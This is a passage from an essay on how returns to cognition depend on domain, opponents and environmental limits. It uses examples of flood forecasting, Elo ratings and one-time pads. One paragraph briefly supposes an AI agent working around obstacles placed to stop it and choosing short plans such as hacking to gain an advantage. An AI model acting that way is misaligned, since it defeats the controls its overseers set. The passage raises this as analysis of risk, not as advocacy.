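Historical evidence has a gap of this kind because it includes almost no observations of individual *c* well above the human range. Barak and Edelman argue that individual intelligence has not held humanity back since the invention of language, because people with the same brains as their ancestors have achieved vastly more by accumulating knowledge. In the formula, this history shows how *P* rises with *i* and *w* while each person's *c* stays about the same.

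Measuring returns in one domain can also mislead because a capable planner may solve the problem in another. Suppose a town loses $10 million whenever it floods. Beyond two weeks, a better forecaster can do almost nothing to reduce the loss, so the returns curve for long-range forecasting is flat. But an engineer could design a levee that works whatever the date of the flood, so the return to thinking about the town's problem is still large.

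Yudkowsky made a similar point with the reactor. Uranium bricks don't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas an intelligent agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it. Critics of Barak and Edelman added that an AI with no advantage in ten-year strategies could choose short plans in fields where it does have one, such as hacking. A full account would therefore use the planner's best result across all the domains it can enter, and nobody has a list of those domains. This makes the proposal least reliable for the planners people most want to apply it to.

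In a contest, the return to a planner's cognition depends on how well its opponent thinks. The Elo system for rating chess players gives two equal players an expected score of 50% each. If one improves by 200 points, that player's expected score rises to 76%. If both improve by 200 points, it stays at 50%, although both now play much better chess. The return to cognition can therefore be large for each player, even though the pair's combined score doesn't change. We can keep the formula by counting the opponent's skill as part of *w*, but then a curve measured against last year's opponents is of little use for predicting returns against next year's. The same is true of contests between designers and attackers of cryptography, and between traders looking for the same underpriced shares.

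### What the older distinction does better

A planner who learns that the elasticity is close to zero knows to stop thinking, but not what to do instead. The older distinction between cognitive and environmental limits is more helpful here, because a planner who knows the limit is environmental can consider whether to buy better instruments, change a rule, or wait. Measuring how *P* responds to *i* and *w* as well would improve the proposal, but it would also bring back, in quantitative form, the question of whether to change the planner or the world. Amodei's five factors likewise explain why returns to intelligence fall by naming things outside the thinker.

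The distinction also allows stronger claims than any measured curve can support. A measurement covers only the planners who took part in it, whereas Shannon's proof about the one-time pad covers every possible eavesdropper. Similarly, no one can always sort five items with six comparisons. These limits depend on conditions, such as never reusing the pad, and a clever agent may try to break those conditions. But as long as the conditions hold, the limits apply no matter how intelligent the agent is.

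Two domains can have equally flat curves for different reasons, and so call for different spending. For example, better analysis of the existing survey hardly improves predictions of children's grades. If the survey covered too few families, an agency should pay to survey more. If interviewers asked the wrong questions, it should pay for a survey with new ones. If the important facts did not exist yet when the survey was done, it should save the money to help children who later start to struggle.
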